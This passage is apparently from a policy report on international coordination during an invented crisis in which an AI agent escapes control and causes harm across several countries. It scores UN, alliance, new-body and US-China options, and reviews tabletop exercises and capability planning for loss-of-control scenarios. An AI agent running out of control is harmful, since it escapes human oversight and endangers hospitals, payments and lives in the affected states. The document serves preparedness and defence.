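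The governments might also disagree about how serious the event was. Zhang and colleagues describe Chinese guidelines, issued in September 2025, that sort AI security incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. The EU's deadlines depend on the type of harm. German and Chinese officials could therefore rate the same failure differently, and a coordinating body would have to convert between their ratings until there was a shared scale.

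### The first week and the first month

After a week, the agent has stopped on every machine where it was found. Governments want to know whether any copies remain, and the Chinese government also wants to know whether the attack was deliberate.

The UN could tell every country which traces to look for. It could also offer investigators whom both the United States and China might accept, but Washington would have to let them see the developer's records. That could take time, as UN chemical weapons inspectors once waited nearly five months to enter Syria. The new body would have the German, Kenyan and Malaysian records and whatever the developer had supplied. These might be enough for a preliminary finding that the event was an accident, but a sceptical Chinese official could point to gaps in the evidence. The G7 would have the fullest technical account but would be the least likely to persuade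 Beijing. Through the bilateral channel, American specialists could describe their findings to Chinese specialists without handing over the records, while Germany and Kenya would rely on the software supplier for news.

After a month, the main tasks are repair, compensation and review. The General Assembly could commission a review, although the UN's scientific panel took about two months to publish its account of the Hugging Face break-in. Kenya would ask the UN for specialists and probably get fewer than it needed. The new body's members could tighten their reporting rules by majority vote. The G7 could set new conditions for AI services used in hospitals, including those in Kenya, whose government would have had no say. The United States and China might trust their channel more than before, or one of them might have stopped answering. Neither would have to tell anyone else what it had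 learned.

### Scores

In the table, a score of 2 means the arrangement would probably do the task in time for all the affected states, 1 means it would act late or only for some of them, and 0 means it would probably not do the task. P marks a score based on precedent, where a comparable body has faced the task in a real emergency or incident, and J marks one based on judgement. The last row is not one of the ten coordination tasks.

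| Task | UN option | New body | Alliance | Bilateral channel | Precedents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 1 J | 1 J | 1 P | 0 J | Allied agencies exposed the Volt Typhoon hackers |
| Notify | 2 J | 1 J | 1 P | 1 J | Australia's alliances brought it no earlier news of the Medicare breach |
| Classify severity | 1 P | 1 J | 1 J | 0 J | Japan took a month to give Fukushima its final rating |
| Declare | 1 P | 1 P | 1 J | 0 J | Hammarskjöld's alert over Congo; WHO's early Ebola declaration |
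| Convene | 2 P | 1 J | 1 P | 1 J | The Security Council met over Congo the same evening; G7 leaders spoke on the day Russia invaded Ukraine |
| Share technical findings | 1 P | 1 J | 1 P | 1 J | The UN panel's account of Hugging Face; the allies' Volt Typhoon advisory |
| Agree containment measures | 1 J | 2 J | 1 J | 1 J | None close enough |
| Inform the public | 1 J | 1 J | 1 J | 1 J | None close enough |
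| Help states without capacity | 1 P | 1 J | 1 P | 0 J | COVAX; the Federal Reserve's choice of swap partners |
| Review afterwards | 1 P | 1 J | 1 J | 0 J | The UN's chemical weapons inquiry in Syria |
| Keep Washington and Beijing in contact | 1 J | 0 J | 0 J | 2 P | The hotline in 1967 |

Across the ten tasks, the UN option scores 12, the new body 11, the alliance 10 and the bilateral channel 5. The gaps between the first three are too small to choose between them. The new body scores 2 for containment only because Malaysia is a member in the scenario, and without Malaysia it would lose its lead over the alliance. The UN scores 2 for notification only if companies or victims report voluntarily. The totals also treat the tasks as equally important, although a retaliatory strike in the first hours could do more harm than the agent.

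Only 13 of the 44 entries rest on precedent. Six are for the UN, five for the alliance, and one each for the new body and the bilateral channel. The new body does not exist, so its scores are mostly guesses.

### What officials found in rehearsal

Officials have rehearsed parts of such a crisis, but no publicly known exercise has had American and Chinese officials respond to one together.

The closest match to the scenario is a set of four American exercises that Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues ran for the research institute RAND and describe in *Infinite Potential* (2025). Groups of 11 to 14 people, including current and former officials, played the president's top security advisers for two hours. They first faced a cyberattack of unknown origin that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and also struck other countries. In the second round, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled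 AI agents were responsible.

The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they saw this as an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese moves, for example around Taiwan. If an AI agent had escaped control, they wanted China's rapid help locking down networks. They recognised that the United States could hardly do both. All four groups wanted to set up a back channel to Beijing about runaway agents before any crisis. They also identified steps worth taking whoever was to blame, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

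These exercises support using a direct line in the first hour and containing the damage before anyone has established the cause. But all the players advised the US government and nobody played China, so the exercises cannot show whether Beijing would have believed a call.

European officials faced a different problem in separate exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). In each, 15 to 20 senior officials acted as a cabinet responding to a scenario in which criminals used a fictional model, FlowGPT, for cyberattacks. The government had backed the model's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake. In the second round, a rival released an equally capable model for anyone to download, which took away the government's leverage over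 a single developer.

The officials spent time debating what they were facing because they had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, and they had to rely on the developer's own account of its model. They disagreed about whether to keep intelligence among trusted allies or share it widely, even with potential adversaries. International negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis. But each country played alone, so the exercises did not test whether the three could have worked together.

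Several other exercises included participants from more than one country or organisation:

- The US cybersecurity agency ran two on AI security incidents, which CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes. The first involved 15 companies and several foreign cyber agencies, according to CyberScoop's *CISA leads first tabletop exercise for AI cybersecurity*. The agency used the lessons for a playbook on sharing information, which it published in January 2025.
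- NATO teams took part in an exercise at JATEC, a NATO–Ukraine centre in Poland, some of them remotely from their home countries. They had difficulty coordinating across time zones, and ministries tended to "work beside each other but not with each other", according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank.
- Technology staff from UN bodies and other international organisations met in Geneva on 6 May 2026 for a simulated crisis that combined disrupted services, misinformation and legal problems. UNICC (2026), the UN's computing centre, ran it. The participants practised protecting their own organisations, which is a different job from coordinating governments.

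The NATO result is a reason not to assume that allies will act quickly. NATO members had standing procedures and a common enemy, but still fell short of what a real crisis would have required.

Most governments have practised less than this. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) used public information to assess 24 countries and found that fewer than 30%, or at most seven, had stable arrangements for cross-border warnings, case sharing and joint exercises. The paper suggests learning from health emergencies, for which WHO runs exercises to test how information and staff would cross borders. The latest, Polaris II, took place in April 2026.

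### Planning for capabilities

Each exercise tests one scenario, and a real emergency may be quite different. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's register of national risks from 2008 to 2020, but the country's preparations did not allow for a disease like COVID-19, which people without symptoms could spread. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue that governments should stop trying to rank AI disasters by likelihood and instead ask which capabilities would be useful in many different disasters.

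Their method, published in August 2026, has three steps. First, they assembled 28 scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. Within each class they varied three features, such as whether anyone intended the harm, to avoid picking only the most familiar scenarios. Second, they listed 65 capabilities, or things a government might do, and judged each against each scenario. They considered whether it would apply, whether the government could do it without special preparation, whether the response would fail without it, how effective it would be, and how much it would harm others. Third, they ranked the capabilities under several decision rules. A "no-regret" capability, for example, is at least moderately effective in many scenarios without doing serious harm.

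The researchers rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, at most twice each, and present the results as an illustration. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under every rule except one, which counted only capabilities able to change the course of a crisis. Under that rule, mobilising institutions counted in 4% of scenarios and restricting the deployment of AI systems in 32%. Coordination was therefore nearly always useful but rarely decisive. This fits the invented scenario, where phone calls and meetings help people find the agent but someone still has to switch it off.

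In some loss-of-control scenarios, the response needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once. If each had an independent 90% chance of working (an invented figure), all 12 would work only 28% of the time. The study is about national governments, but an international response that passes from one institution to another could fail in the same way.

### Several institutions at once

A regime complex is a set of overlapping institutions with no overall head. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted that one would develop for AI, much as one did for climate change. Climate policy has a UN treaty, a scientific panel, several funds, development banks and smaller clubs such as the G20, and none of them can give the others orders.

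Such a system lets each institution have the members its task requires, and lets governments begin with non-binding arrangements while they negotiate treaties. But the paper treats cyberspace as a cautionary example, because discord among the major powers has left its institutions badly fragmented. AI already has many overlapping forums, so the practical question is whether governments can give each one a specific job in an emergency.

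In one plausible division, the direct line would be used for the first hour, AI security institutes would diagnose the problem, and the UN would handle notification, assistance and review. The UN would coordinate the other institutions more than it would coordinate states. It would keep a single record of the case, track which organisation was doing what, and press those that were late. The IAEA already keeps a joint plan of this kind for radiation emergencies.

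Chatham House considers the international network of AI institutes the best home for teams of technical responders, because its members already test models together and have agreements with leading companies. It proposes starting with allies that share intelligence. In the scenario, such a team could work quickly with the developer, but Beijing would not trust the team because the network excludes China. A second team that included Chinese specialists could examine selected records in a neutral country. Chatham House lists Singapore and Switzerland among the middle powers that could provide venues.

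Regional networks could fill other gaps. Tang (2026), Taiwan's first digital minister, proposed a regional AI crisis liaison network that would extend the contacts computer security teams already have through FIRST, their worldwide forum, and APCERT, its Asia-Pacific counterpart. APCERT has members in China, Malaysia and Taiwan. A UN list of government contacts might omit Taiwan because it is not a UN member, although its disease control agency was among the first to ask WHO about the outbreak in Wuhan.

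### Agreements drafted in advance

Governments would have to agree on these roles before a crisis, but they could do so in the ready-made texts that Chatham House recommends, without approving a complete treaty. Chatham House gives the example of the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which limits the refrigerant gases known as HFCs. A US-led draft had been ready for years, so governments could move fairly quickly once they had the political will, though the draft did not create that will.

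Chatham House sets three conditions for a useful draft. Governments must agree on its scope, main obligations and wording, and broadly on how to enforce it. It should be divided into separate parts so that governments can use the ones that suit the crisis. It should also rely on existing enforcement bodies where possible. Harder questions, such as who pays, can wait until governments decide whether to bring the text into force.

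In the invented emergency, a few pages of rules would cover most needs. They would set the terms on which investigators could see a developer's records, provide a standard request to shut down machines in another country, and specify who warns whom. Some needs could be met without any agreement between states. Chatham House suggests that the Financial Stability Board could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks that AI causes, which would help with the failed payments.

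### Who would be in charge?

The main objection to a combined system is that everyone might expect someone else to act. The Carnegie Endowment acknowledges that a regime complex with no coordinator can produce gaps, duplication and incoherence, and that dissatisfied countries can turn to whichever forum suits them. In the scenario, Washington might tell Beijing about the agent and assume that the UN would warn Kenya, while the UN's duty officer assumed that Washington had already done so. The developer might receive three different requests for the same records. Later, the United States could take the case to the G7 and China to WAICO.

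A single organisation would not remove this problem, because it could not command the US or Chinese government either. But a combined system has more handovers, and each needs a rule. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues recommend that governments name a lead institution for each type of crisis in advance. The UN has done something similar in humanitarian emergencies since 2005, with one agency leading each kind of aid, such as WHO for health. The lead agency is expected to provide that aid itself when nobody else does, if it has the money and access.

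| Stage | Who leads | Who steps in if the lead fails | What governments must settle beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | Washington and Beijing | Another government that both trust | Which events justify a call |
| Warning other countries | The UN's duty officer | Computer security networks | How long the UN waits before sending a warning without the two powers' consent |
| Diagnosis | AI security institutes | Computer security teams | Who may see which records, and where |
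| Containment | The developer, and the state where the machines are | Network operators and the states under attack | Who can order a shutdown at night |
| Help and review | The UN | Regional bodies and willing states | Money, and access to records |

The waiting period in the second row may be the most important detail. Without a limit, the two powers could keep an incident to themselves indefinitely, and the rest of the system might never start. If the UN could send a warning after, say, six hours on credible suspicion alone, either government's silence would only delay the response.

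Under the UN aviation agency's standards, the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries that designed, built, registered and operated the aircraft are entitled to take part. Similarly, the country harmed by an AI system could lead the investigation, and the developer's country and the country hosting the servers would have the right to join. In this scenario, three countries are harmed and one of them suspects the developer's government, so they would also need a way to choose which of them leads. They could delegate the role, as Ukraine did in 2014 when it asked the Netherlands to lead the inquiry into the downing of flight MH17.

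Governments could make these rules more credible by practising them. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the US and Chinese governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. Mengesha suggests that companies filing response plans in his proposed registry post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met.

Overlap can also make a response more reliable. If each of the 12 necessary capabilities has a backup in another institution, with a 70% chance of working when the first one fails, the chance that all 12 are available rises from 28% to 69%. This assumes that the failures are independent, and some would not be. A second network can pass on a warning if the UN's duty officer misses a call, but no other institution can supply the developer's records if Washington withholds them.
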